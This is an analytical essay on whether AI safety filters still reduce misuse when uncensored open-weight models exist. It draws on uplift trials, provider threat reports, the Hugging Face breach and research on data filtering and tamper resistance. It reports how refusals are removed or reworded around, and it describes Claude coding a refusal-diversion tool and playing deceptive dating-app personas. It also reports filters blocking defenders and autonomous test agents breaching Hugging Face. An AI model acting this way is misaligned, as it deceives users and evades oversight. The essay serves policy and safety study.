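Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reject much of the argument about tacit knowledge. They think assessments that rely on this argument create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They argue that most of what makes a technical project succeed can be put into words, and that a language model can supply those words.

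Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They report that the models gave accurate instructions, and conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

The Norwegian case suggests that a determined person can learn demanding work alone. But the man did so before chatbots of this kind existed, so his case is better evidence that the barrier is low than that models lower it. Two people equipped to assess the guidance in the poliovirus conversations judged it good, but this does not show that a beginner could follow it. Most of Hong and colleagues' participants could not complete related work even with access to newer models.

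Brent and McKelvey still have a point that the laboratory trial does not answer. Its participants were mostly students paid by the hour, who worked in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, while an attacker might keep trying for a year. The unusually persistent person matters most, and a model could make a large difference to that person even if the average effect across 153 ordinary volunteers were close to zero.

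### Trained scientists and newer models

Trained biologists already have the practical skills that novices lack, so their main obstacle is more likely to be a lack of information. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 30,000 researchers have the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus. Few of them are likely to want to cause a pandemic, but one who did would start far ahead of any novice.

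AI developers have tested both groups before releasing their models. According to Zhang and colleagues, novices in Anthropic's trials made notable gains in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic later ran trials with biologists who had PhD-level training. In its trial of Claude Opus 4.5, those with the model did 1.97 times as well as those with only the internet on a written task about reconstructing a virus. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with the model scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but even the best plans were not fully viable.

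These results suggest that models do improve written plans, including those of experts, who have more use for the help. The results come from the company that sells the models, though a developer has little obvious reason to exaggerate this particular ability. They also cover only written plans. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial that compares experts with and without models, or one like Hong and colleagues' that uses 2026 models. Other laboratory trials with novices were pilots with ten people or fewer. The best evidence on hands-on laboratory work is therefore more than a year old, and models have improved considerably since then.

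### What carries over to uncensored models

Most of these trials used closed models. Only Gopal and colleagues gave people an uncensored open-weight model, and they had no internet-only group for comparison.

| Trial | Participants | Models | Safeguards | Result compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | 17 people of mixed experience | Llama-2-70B (open-weight) | Removed from one of two versions | No such group |
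| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams of three | Two models from summer 2023 | In place | Plans 0.22 points lower out of 9, not significant |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists, 50 students | GPT-4 (closed) | No refusals for the biologists | Accuracy 0.88 and 0.25 points higher out of 10, not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several closed models of 2025 | In place | Over 17% correct, against about 5% |
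| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Several closed models of mid-2025 | Safety classifiers off | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% |

The two trials published in 2026 are still a reasonable guide to what a large uncensored model can do. Both gave people access to o3. When OpenAI attacked its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, the resulting model did not refuse and came close to o3 on several biology tests. Open-weight models have become more capable since then, so someone with access to a large one today can probably get at least as much help with written problems as Zhang and colleagues' participants did.

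The trials probably overstate the help available from the small models that most people run at home. Zhang and colleagues' participants also had a Google tool that searches the web and writes long research reports, and they used it in more than a third of the tasks. A home user with one small model has nothing comparable unless they set it up themselves. Removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at reasoning or too optimistic, and a novice may not notice either fault.

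In the laboratory study, Hong and colleagues gave people the best closed models with their safety classifiers off, and the completion rate did not rise. So for a novice working by hand in mid-2025, an uncensored model may have added little and the filters on closed models prevented little. On written problems, both kinds of model probably add a lot to what a search engine provides.

### Hacking and fraud

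None of these trials covers hacking or fraud, and the biology results are a poor guide to either. Arguments that rely on the need for materials and manual skill are much weaker here, because a hacker doesn't need a laboratory and can carry out the instructions on the computer that displays them. A model with the right tools can do much of that work itself, as open-weight models have done on simulated company networks. A search engine can find a description of an attack, but it can't carry out the attack or try another approach if the first one fails.

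The effect on fraud is less clear. A search engine can find an old scam letter, but a model can write a new one for each victim in the victim's own language and keep up the conversation afterwards, which saves the criminal a lot of labour. Finding out how much more money victims lose as a result would take a separate trial, since virology test scores don't measure this.

### The search engine has changed

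Search engines now often show an answer written by a language model above the list of links, though people who compare models with a search engine usually have only the links in mind. Both 2026 trials kept these answers from their internet-only groups. Hong and colleagues blocked them on the participants' devices and network, and Zhang and colleagues had participants use a version of the search page without them. This was necessary for a clean comparison, but the trials therefore measured what models add to an older kind of search.

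A chatbot probably adds less to a search engine that gives AI answers than to one that only lists links. Suppose that 1% of people succeed at some task with a list of links, 2% with AI answers in the search results and 3% with an uncensored model. The uncensored model triples the success rate compared with links but raises it by only half compared with AI answers, although it is equally useful in both cases. As search engines rely more on language models, it will become easier to say that a model adds little to a search engine, but this will be less reassuring because the search engine itself will give more help.

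The internet-only groups also lacked help from other people. Hong and colleagues let their participants read discussion forums but not post on them, and blocked email and messaging. Outside a trial, a beginner can describe a failed experiment to strangers and may get a reply from someone who has had the same problem. The restrictions therefore make the models look more useful than they would be to an ordinary student. They matter less for someone planning an attack, who has good reason not to ask strangers. An uncensored model on that person's own computer can answer follow-up questions without anyone else knowing.

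With AI answers, a search engine may now do nearly everything a chatbot does for an ordinary chemistry question. But those answers come from a model on the provider's servers, so the provider can filter them and may show only links in response to a dangerous question. The searcher then has roughly what the internet-only groups had, which makes those groups a fairer comparison for dangerous questions than for harmless ones.

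## What filters still do when an uncensored model is available

The argument that uncensored models make filters ineffective also assumes that people refused by a filtered model switch to an uncensored one, and that filters only block answers. The evidence on switching is patchy, but it suggests that many misusers stay with closed models. Filters on a company's own servers also do more than block answers, as the chikungunya case showed.

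### What a refusal costs the person refused

Filters delay people who act on impulse. Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot for abusive messages to send to a former friend, and the chatbot refuses. The teenager then has to know that uncensored models exist, find one, and either install a program and download a large file or open an account with a company that hosts one. None of this is difficult, but it might take half an hour, and the anger may have passed by then. There is little direct evidence about such people. Download counts only cover people who got an uncensored model, so they can't show how many others gave up. The delay is also getting shorter, because browser-based services cut it to a few minutes.

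A novice willing to spend weeks on a plan can easily spend an evening installing an uncensored model. Switching mainly reduces the quality of the help, since a small home model makes mistakes that a novice will struggle to notice. But the novice may not need to switch if rewording the request works. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial seem to have had little trouble getting answers from filtered models. A filter that people can get around so easily achieves little whether or not uncensored models exist.

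A skilled group can rent servers, run the largest open-weight models and remove the refusals itself. If a closed model refuses to help, the group has to do some set-up work and loses whatever advantage the best closed model has over the best open-weight one. In hacking, that advantage is a lead of months.

In the invented example of 1,000 misusers, a filter limits the share of impulsive people who switch to an uncensored model and leaves novices with a tool that gives them a lower chance of success. Neither effect is large for skilled groups, so they have presumably moved to uncensored models already.

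### Misusers who stayed with closed models

Many criminals have not switched to uncensored models. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, when thousands of uncensored models were free to download. Several of the people it describes committed further crimes to get access to Claude. A lone French-speaking hacktivist, who broke into at least 14 organisations, worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a company's model at the key owner's expense. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

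These people badly wanted closed models, but not necessarily because the models were better. A stolen key also gave them free computing power and made their activity look like the key owner's. More importantly, Claude did much of what they asked, and someone who gets the help they want has no reason to switch to an uncensored model. The cases are therefore stronger evidence that closed models appeal to criminals than that the filters had any effect.

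Cases where the safeguards did get in the way are more informative. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all, and the group hid its purpose and carried on. After an apparently failed test launch, it returned within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking propagandist asked for an article naming real people as militants, to get the security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

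Anthropic's classifiers block work on making viruses such as bird flu more dangerous, but its weakest models had looser safeguards. A researcher working on bird flu therefore settled for those models and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical. A stronger open-weight model was probably available by then, given CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researcher may not have known about it, or may have found Claude more convenient.

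The operator of the chikungunya platform kept using Claude and switched models only for the requests it refused. A Chinese defence researcher building software to plan attacks on air defences also ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that a filtered frontier model and a weaker unfiltered one can together enable misuse that neither enables alone, so the two can be complements as well as substitutes.

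OpenAI and Google have described similar behaviour. In October 2025 OpenAI reported on Russian-speaking malware developers who kept using ChatGPT after it had refused their openly malicious requests. The following month Google described malware that Russian state hackers had used in Ukraine. The malware got its commands from an ordinary open-weight Qwen model hosted online, not an uncensored one.

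All these reports have the same bias, because a company sees only its own users. Suppose 100 misusers meet a refusal, 80 move to a model on their own machines, and 20 stay. The company can investigate only the 20 who stayed, and its report would look much the same if only 10 had moved. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable cases, not typical ones. The threat reports therefore show that some capable misusers stay with closed models, but not what share of them do.

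Image generation gives us reason not to assume that the share is high. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. These are not language models, but misusers evidently adopt open-weight tools in large numbers when the tools are good enough for what they want.

### What a provider can see

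On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published five biology cases, which it describes as uses of Claude that could support the development of biological weapons. Some coverage sounded more definite, such as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

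| Research | What the classifier did | What the investigation found |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the requests | A covert platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with military links |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models | A researcher who concealed their location and probably had access to virus samples |
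| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Let it through | A reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Largely let it through | A state-supported programme covering both painkilling and paralysing targets |
| Redesigning toxins | Largely let it through | A national programme, and a user who wanted the toxins described vaguely in progress reports |

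Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the chikungunya case, it also worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised where the traffic came from.

Most of the individual requests in these cases could have come from any biology department. Research on how a virus evades immunity may help someone improve a vaccine or make the virus more dangerous, and the text of a question often doesn't show which. The requests looked suspicious because of their circumstances, such as a military institute behind an apparently civilian grant, or an account with a randomly generated email address and a disguised location. An output filter that checks one answer at a time can't use all of this information, but investigators with access to the account's history can.

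If the bird flu researcher had downloaded an uncensored model and run it on a private machine, there would have been no account to examine, no traffic to trace and no company to notify anyone. The police might have found the conversations by seizing the computer, but they would have needed some other reason to search it.

Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed the findings before publication. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, she called them real-world evidence for the concern that bad actors were covertly using advanced AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens. Anthropic is more cautious, saying the cases are not evidence that Claude is about to make a biological attack possible. Its review of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in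 adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The monitoring had mixed results. After the operator of the chikungunya platform returned, Claude gave editorial help with papers from the same research. Part of the platform's traffic went through a service that keeps no records, which made it harder to monitor. But because the operator kept using Claude, Anthropic could see what the operator did next. Claude also wrote much of the code that diverted refused prompts to other models, after the developers presented the task as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

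A critic could accept all of this and still want the company to drop the filters and rely on monitoring, since the classifier did little to bring three of the five cases to light. The chikungunya case is the best reply, because the block prompted the investigation and also withheld help while it was under way. The critic is right, though, that the provider loses sight of people who move to private machines after a refusal. How often this happens is unknown, for the same reason that the share who switch is unknown.

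Monitoring is particularly useful against fraud, where each message can look harmless. Anthropic describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play most of the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 personas exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 real users, who had to pay to keep talking. The studio's instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-play app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The deception was visible only when looking at the whole operation. Anthropic then banned the accounts and passed details to Apple, Google and other AI companies. If the studio had used a large open-weight model, which could probably have written the same messages, Anthropic would not have known about the fraud.

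### People who never wanted a harmful answer

The calculations about switching include only misusers, but most people who use a chatbot are not trying to misuse it. An answer they did not ask for can still harm some of them. The GPT-4o update that encouraged self-harm put ordinary ChatGPT users at risk, and the availability of uncensored models on Hugging Face did not change that risk.

A filter protects users who aren't trying to get around it, even if other people can. A company that puts a chatbot on its website wants that protection for its customers, and so does a school that gives one to children. Uncensored models would matter to these groups only if a business built a product on one without telling its users.

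This protection is also imperfect. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled from the dating apps, users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Claude sometimes identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied in character. The app's developer had given Claude its role, and the users did not know they were talking to a machine.

### How often filters work and how often they misfire

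In January 2025 Anthropic published tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters on requests and answers that it trained using written rules about what to allow. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was small enough to be chance, and increased the computing needed by about 24%. A year later Anthropic described a version that needed less computing and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

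These are a company's figures for its own product. They are also a poor guide to how well a filter would stop fraud or hacking, because these filters were designed mainly for questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

Dangerous requests are so rare that most of the requests a filter blocks are harmless, even if its rate of false refusals is very low. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly refuses 0.05% of the rest will block 95 dangerous requests and about 500 harmless ones, so 84% of its blocks will be mistakes. If it wrongly refuses 0.38% instead, it will block about 3,800 harmless requests, and nearly 98% of its blocks will be mistakes.

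Filters' mistakes also affect some users more than others, since a virologist or a security engineer may encounter them every day while someone planning a holiday may never see one. Anthropic has added to the burden on biologists by launching its recent models, particularly Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that restrict a wide range of questions with both beneficial and harmful uses. It did so out of caution because it can no longer show that its best models are too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

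The biology cases show how hard it is to decide what a classifier should block. Anthropic designed its classifier to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons while allowing much advanced research. The classifier therefore let Claude Opus 5 draft the whole orthopoxvirus grant application in about an hour. A stricter classifier would have blocked that application, but it would also have blocked many that lead to treatments. Anthropic concludes that in highly technical work, where intent is hard to identify, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm".

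There is some evidence that stronger safeguards discourage misuse of the best models. In the hacking cases, Anthropic found malicious activity on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none on Fable or Mythos, which have tighter restrictions. The filters may explain the difference, but the public cannot use Mythos, Fable was new for much of the period, and Anthropic may have missed some cases.

### The Hugging Face investigation

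The most prominent recent example of the drawbacks of filters is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Autonomous AI agents broke into part of the company's systems over a weekend and stole passwords and other credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face wanted a language model to help work out what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

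Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. This required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. None of the attack data or stolen credentials had to leave the company.

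Hugging Face did not yet know that the agents were OpenAI's, and noted that the attacker could have used either a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI's role became public days later, in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) and elsewhere. The agents had attacked Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test. Because they were not using a public service, the incident provides little evidence of how well the filters on such services stop outside criminals. It also isn't a case of an uncensored open-weight model causing harm.

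The Hugging Face case is much better evidence that filters can hinder defenders. An investigator has to show the model the same commands that an attacker would, so a filter that judges only the text will often treat the two alike. The attacker can avoid this by using an uncensored model, but a defender who depends on a closed service is left without the model's help during an incident. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to recover because it had engineers who could set up a large model quickly.

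Still, Hugging Face writes that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to choose and test in advance a capable model that they can run themselves. GLM-5.2 was an ordinary open-weight model, and nobody had to strip out its refusals for this work, so the case supports publishing weights more than it supports uncensored versions. A provider could also remove much of the difficulty by letting verified investigators use its models with fewer restrictions.

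### The open letter and Amodei's reply

Eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, a group of technology companies published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the letter to the shock of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price. The Trump administration had been considering action against open-weight models, including sanctions on Chinese developers. The letter had 25 signatories on its first day, 24 July (Lichtenberg, 2026), and 77 by the time Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later (PPC Land).

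Microsoft and the other signatories oppose prohibition partly because they expect attackers to use advanced AI and think defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They also think openness can improve safety. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards for it, whereas a closed model can fail in ways that nobody outside the company notices. If everyone relies on a few closed models, one failure can affect many people at once.

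Hugging Face's experience fits this argument closely, since an open-weight model helped the defenders when closed models refused. But the letter is about whether governments should restrict open weights. It does not call for companies to remove the filters from their own services, and OpenAI and Google, which both signed it, run closed models with filters.

Amodei had not signed, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. In his reply, published by Anthropic, he denies that the company has ever advocated one and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thinks banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he believes these models may carry a higher risk than closed ones, because they are hard to safeguard,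 monitor or withdraw.

Unlike the signatories, he doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access to a capability necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants mandatory safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to settle the question in each field with evidence.

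Both sides have money at stake. The signatories include companies that sell chips, rent out computing power or publish open-weight models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Their arguments can both be right because they concern different dangers. A software company can repair a flaw within days once a model has helped to find it, which favours giving defenders wide access. No comparable repair exists for a population without immunity to a new virus. However, Amodei's fear about biology depends on models more capable than those in the published laboratory trials, and he presents it as a hypothesis to test.

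### How far a filter still helps, by type of harm

A filter helps more when the available uncensored model is worse at the task and when the harm is visible in a single answer. Almost any uncensored model can write abusive text, so people can get around a filter by switching models. The filter still matters to impulsive people and to those who would otherwise receive abuse or dangerous encouragement they didn't ask for. In fraud, individual messages often look innocent, so monitoring accounts helps more than blocking messages.

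Filters can withhold more capability in hacking, where the best closed models are still ahead of open ones, but they also do the most damage to legitimate work there. In biology, a filter can withhold help that matters to a novice on paper, but it is much less certain that this help would have led to a working pathogen. Biology filters also let through much of the research that trained scientists do.

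| Type of harm | How far a filter still helps | Main evidence | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive text | Hardly at all against determined people; somewhat against impulsive ones; considerably for users who never sought it | Small uncensored models answer most such requests; OpenAI withdrew a model that had encouraged self-harm | Good on the supply of substitutes, weak on how many refused users give up |
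| Fraud | Little by blocking single messages; more when a block or other warning leads to an investigation | The dating apps that Anthropic shut down; criminal services that already run on uncensored models | A few detailed cases, with no measure of money saved |
| Hacking | Delays misuse of the newest abilities by some months, at a cost to defenders | AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months; criminals who stole access to Claude; the blocked investigation at Hugging Face | Good on the lag, moderate on what misusers prefer |
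| Biological weapons | Probably most for detailed help with known dangerous pathogens; little for research with both good and bad uses | Novices' large gains on written problems; the chikungunya and bird flu cases that Anthropic disclosed | Good for written work, weak for laboratory work and for any attack prevented |

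## Safeguards that do not depend on filtering answers

A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer filter its answers. Other safeguards have to be built into the model before release or work outside it, for example at the website that distributes the files or the company that sells synthetic DNA. Only a few of these measures help against uncensored models that people have already downloaded.

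### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights. A developer can instead try to keep the model from ever learning it. The non-profit research group EleutherAI explains in *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of its own experiment, that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses.

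O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and removed hazardous documents from the training text of some of them. The models were otherwise identical, so the researchers could attribute differences in knowledge to the missing documents. They used the subjects covered by the biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the exam that Dombrowski and colleagues also used, as a stand-in for real weapons knowledge.

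To choose what to remove, the researchers had a language model list the characteristic terms in 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects, about 6,000 terms in all. A program then searched more than 400 million training documents for those terms, and around 92% of the documents passed. The researchers either deleted the rest or used a classifier to separate hazardous papers from ordinary biology and kept the ordinary ones. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

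A model could score 46% on the exam by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model couldn't compare the options, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed their scores on general knowledge and reasoning, although the strictest filter, which deleted every flagged document throughout training, slightly reduced general knowledge. That filter must also have deleted a good deal of harmless text, since "pathogen" was one of the flagged terms.

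The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on about 300 million tokens from the hazardous papers, in 10,000 small adjustments to the weights. The filtered models learned some of the material but scored noticeably lower than the model trained on unfiltered data from the start. Earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred adjustments.

This is a large improvement, but the attack still needed only about 0.05% as much text as the original training and 17 hours on two high-end processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main difficulty would be getting the right documents. The hazardous papers and the exam cost their creators over $200,000, and the researchers suggest that a comparable collection might take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. Removing a model's refusals costs far less. EleutherAI claims only that filtering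 the data makes a model resistant to tampering, and hopes this is enough against people who have little data.

That hope is weaker if misusers can share their work. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can make difficult modifications once and publish the result for ordinary users. The hobbyists who remove refusals today may not want to spend months collecting papers on pathogens, but only one group would need to restore the missing knowledge and upload the model.

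### When someone supplies the missing facts

A model can use a fact it never learned if the fact is in the text it receives. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it.

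The researchers compared data filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing when a hazardous subject comes up.

| What the attacker does | Model with filtered training data | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Trains it further on harmless encyclopedia articles | Hazardous knowledge stays low | Hazardous knowledge soon returns |
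| Trains it further on hazardous papers | Regains part of the knowledge | Soon regains all of it |
| Gives it the abstract that contains the answer | Answers nearly as well as an unfiltered model | Mostly fails to answer |
| Trains it on hazardous papers and also gives it the abstract | Answers | Answers |

The two defences have different weaknesses, so a model with both is harder to misuse than a model with only one. But no combination withstood the attack in the last row.

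How much this matters depends on how a misuser would find the right text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can supply the missing facts, the model probably adds little, because the person could have used the search tool directly. The trial by Zhang and colleagues is evidence against this, since novices with only the internet got nearly all the questions wrong. A filtered model could still explain a paper to such a person, but it might be bad at choosing one, because it wouldn't know what to look for. The experiment didn't test this, since the researchers gave each model the correct abstract instead of asking it to search.

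The same weakness is useful to honest users. A vaccine researcher with a filtered model can give it the papers the work requires. A company with a closed model could also connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for customers it trusts, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. This partly answers the complaint that filtering makes open-weight models worse for science, though a model given one paper is less useful than a model trained on the whole field.

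### How far the result extends

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and deliberately weak. The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard exam, and they did not train the models to hold a conversation. An exam also can't show whether a filtered model would be less useful in a laboratory.

OpenAI had little success when it halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues infer that the results may depend on the details of the filtering. They say the two cases are hard to compare because developers rarely publish how much they removed or how. They also say it is unclear whether larger models need stricter filtering. A model that learns more from each document might pick up a subject from the few documents the filter misses, or work out a hazardous fact from several harmless ones.

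Tse and colleagues are more confident, calling data filtering one of the most durable defences available and citing three papers from 2025, including *Deep Ignorance*. One of the other two supports the claim only weakly. It describes a model trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked versions of that model, those versions did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered models.

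O'Brien and colleagues suggest that data filtering works on specialised scientific facts because these appear in a small fraction of documents, so a developer can remove nearly all of them. They suggest that a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime from almost anywhere, because neither depends on particular facts. If they are right, data filtering is suited to biological weapons but does little about harassment. Fraud looks equally hard to filter out, since a scam letter requires only ordinary fluent writing. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering would work for hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack a system is so closely tied to that needed to defend it.

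Filtering training data can't change a model that is already public. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 retain whatever they learned in training, and misusers can keep running them after better-filtered models appear. Filtering could only keep future models from adding to what misusers already have.

### Safeguards meant to survive tampering

Other researchers try to make a model safer after it has learned something dangerous. One approach is "unlearning", further training meant to erase the model's knowledge of a subject. Tse and colleagues report that current methods tend to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that researchers have defeated leading methods by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

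O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching their models falsehoods by having Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong information and mixing these versions into the last stage of training. They expected this to work better than leaving the papers out, but it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that text that only sounded like biology helped the models guess.

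Most work on tamper-resistant safeguards has tested them against harmful fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper, examines attacks that involve no training. Someone who runs a model on their own machine can manipulate the text it starts from, or alter its internal signals as it runs, with much less effort than fine-tuning takes. The researchers tried such attacks on three models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. One had safety measures built into its early training, and another had a safeguard designed to ruin the model if anyone fine-tuned it for harm. These safeguards were brittle, and the models gave harmful responses much more often under attack.

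The result mostly concerns whether a model will answer, not whether it knows the answer. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked their filtered models without training them further. These attacks had little effect when the model couldn't compare the answer options. One attack on the models' internal signals worked surprisingly well on ordinary multiple-choice questions, though the researchers suspect it improved the models' guessing more than it recovered knowledge.

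More ambitious designs are at an early stage. Tse and colleagues describe attempts to confine a dangerous capability to one part of a model, which the developer could then leave out of the published version. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. Encrypted weights that run only with permission are also unproven on frontier models.

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems with open-weight models, grouped under training data, tamper-resistant training, tests of tampering, staged release, and tracing models after release. They say research on safety tools for these models is limited, and ask developers to be more open about their methods and test results as well as their weights. Built-in safeguards cannot help with models that have already been released.

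### Testing first and holding the weights back

Developers can use test results to decide not to publish a model, although testing doesn't make the model safer by itself. Tse and colleagues recommend sorting models into three zones. The developer publishes the weights of a green-zone model, limits or delays access to a yellow-zone model, and suspends the release of a red-zone model. A model qualifies for the green zone only if the risk is broadly acceptable even for an uncensored version. They want stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a closed model's filters and account bans reduce the risk.

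Developers have to test the model that attackers could make, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues would scale the testing to what is already available. An open-weight model that exceeds the best closed models would get the most thorough tests and an outside audit, while one well behind them would get a lighter check. They also advise developers to review the cumulative trend, because small risks can add up.

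In practice, developers mostly judge their own models. In an opinion piece in Transformer, three researchers note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. They want shared standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models. According to Tse and colleagues, the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest open models to test them and report serious incidents, and someone who changes a model substantially can take on a developer's duties. Few of the anonymous people who upload uncensored models seem likely to comply.

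Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai, which co-wrote their framework, first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights last. This gave defenders some notice but didn't produce lasting safeguards. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after Anthropic removed the model's safety restrictions.

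Withholding the weights altogether would have prevented this. For a new model, it is the surest of these measures, as long as nobody steals or leaks them. It can't affect models already published, and like a filter, it only delays misuse until someone releases an open-weight model of similar ability.

Withholding weights also has the largest downside. Tse and colleagues report that people use open weights to study how models work inside, to adapt models to languages that commercial developers neglect, and to run them where data can't leave the building or the internet is unreliable. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier. The research behind *Deep Ignorance* also depends on openness, since EleutherAI published its models so that others could attack them.

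A developer could preserve some of these benefits by giving approved researchers access to the weights. This would meet an auditor's needs but do less for a clinic with no internet connection or an unapproved start-up, and each additional approved user could leak the weights. For most open-weight models, the benefits probably justify release, because a model well below the frontier adds little to what misusers already have. The case for release is much weaker for a model that would give novices substantial new help with a pathogen, because no update could withdraw that help later.

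### What hosting platforms remove

Platforms can act against models that are already public, at least the copies on their own servers. Hugging Face's rules forbid content designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. According to the copy of the rules in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, clear violations are subject to immediate action.

The rules don't clearly cover uncensored models, which can write malicious code even though their makers may not have designed them for that. In July 2026, Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face with tags that indicate missing safeguards. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. In November, the same person still had another altered GLM-5.3 on the site, available to users who accepted a page of conditions. Other people's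 models also remained available even though their descriptions mentioned attacks, and the makers of one claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware.

Hugging Face didn't tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one and left the others. If the advertising was the reason, an uploader can avoid removal by describing the same model more blandly. A platform could rely less on descriptions by tracing which models derive from which, as Lin and colleagues did, but it would still have to decide whether removing refusals is itself a violation.

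Hugging Face argues in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that openness spreads power and lets more people examine possible harms, while accepting that it also means less control over risk. The company adds that models are hard to moderate because they can produce such varied content. This is a fair point about general models, because a platform can inspect an image before deciding whether to delete it but can't inspect everything a model might write.

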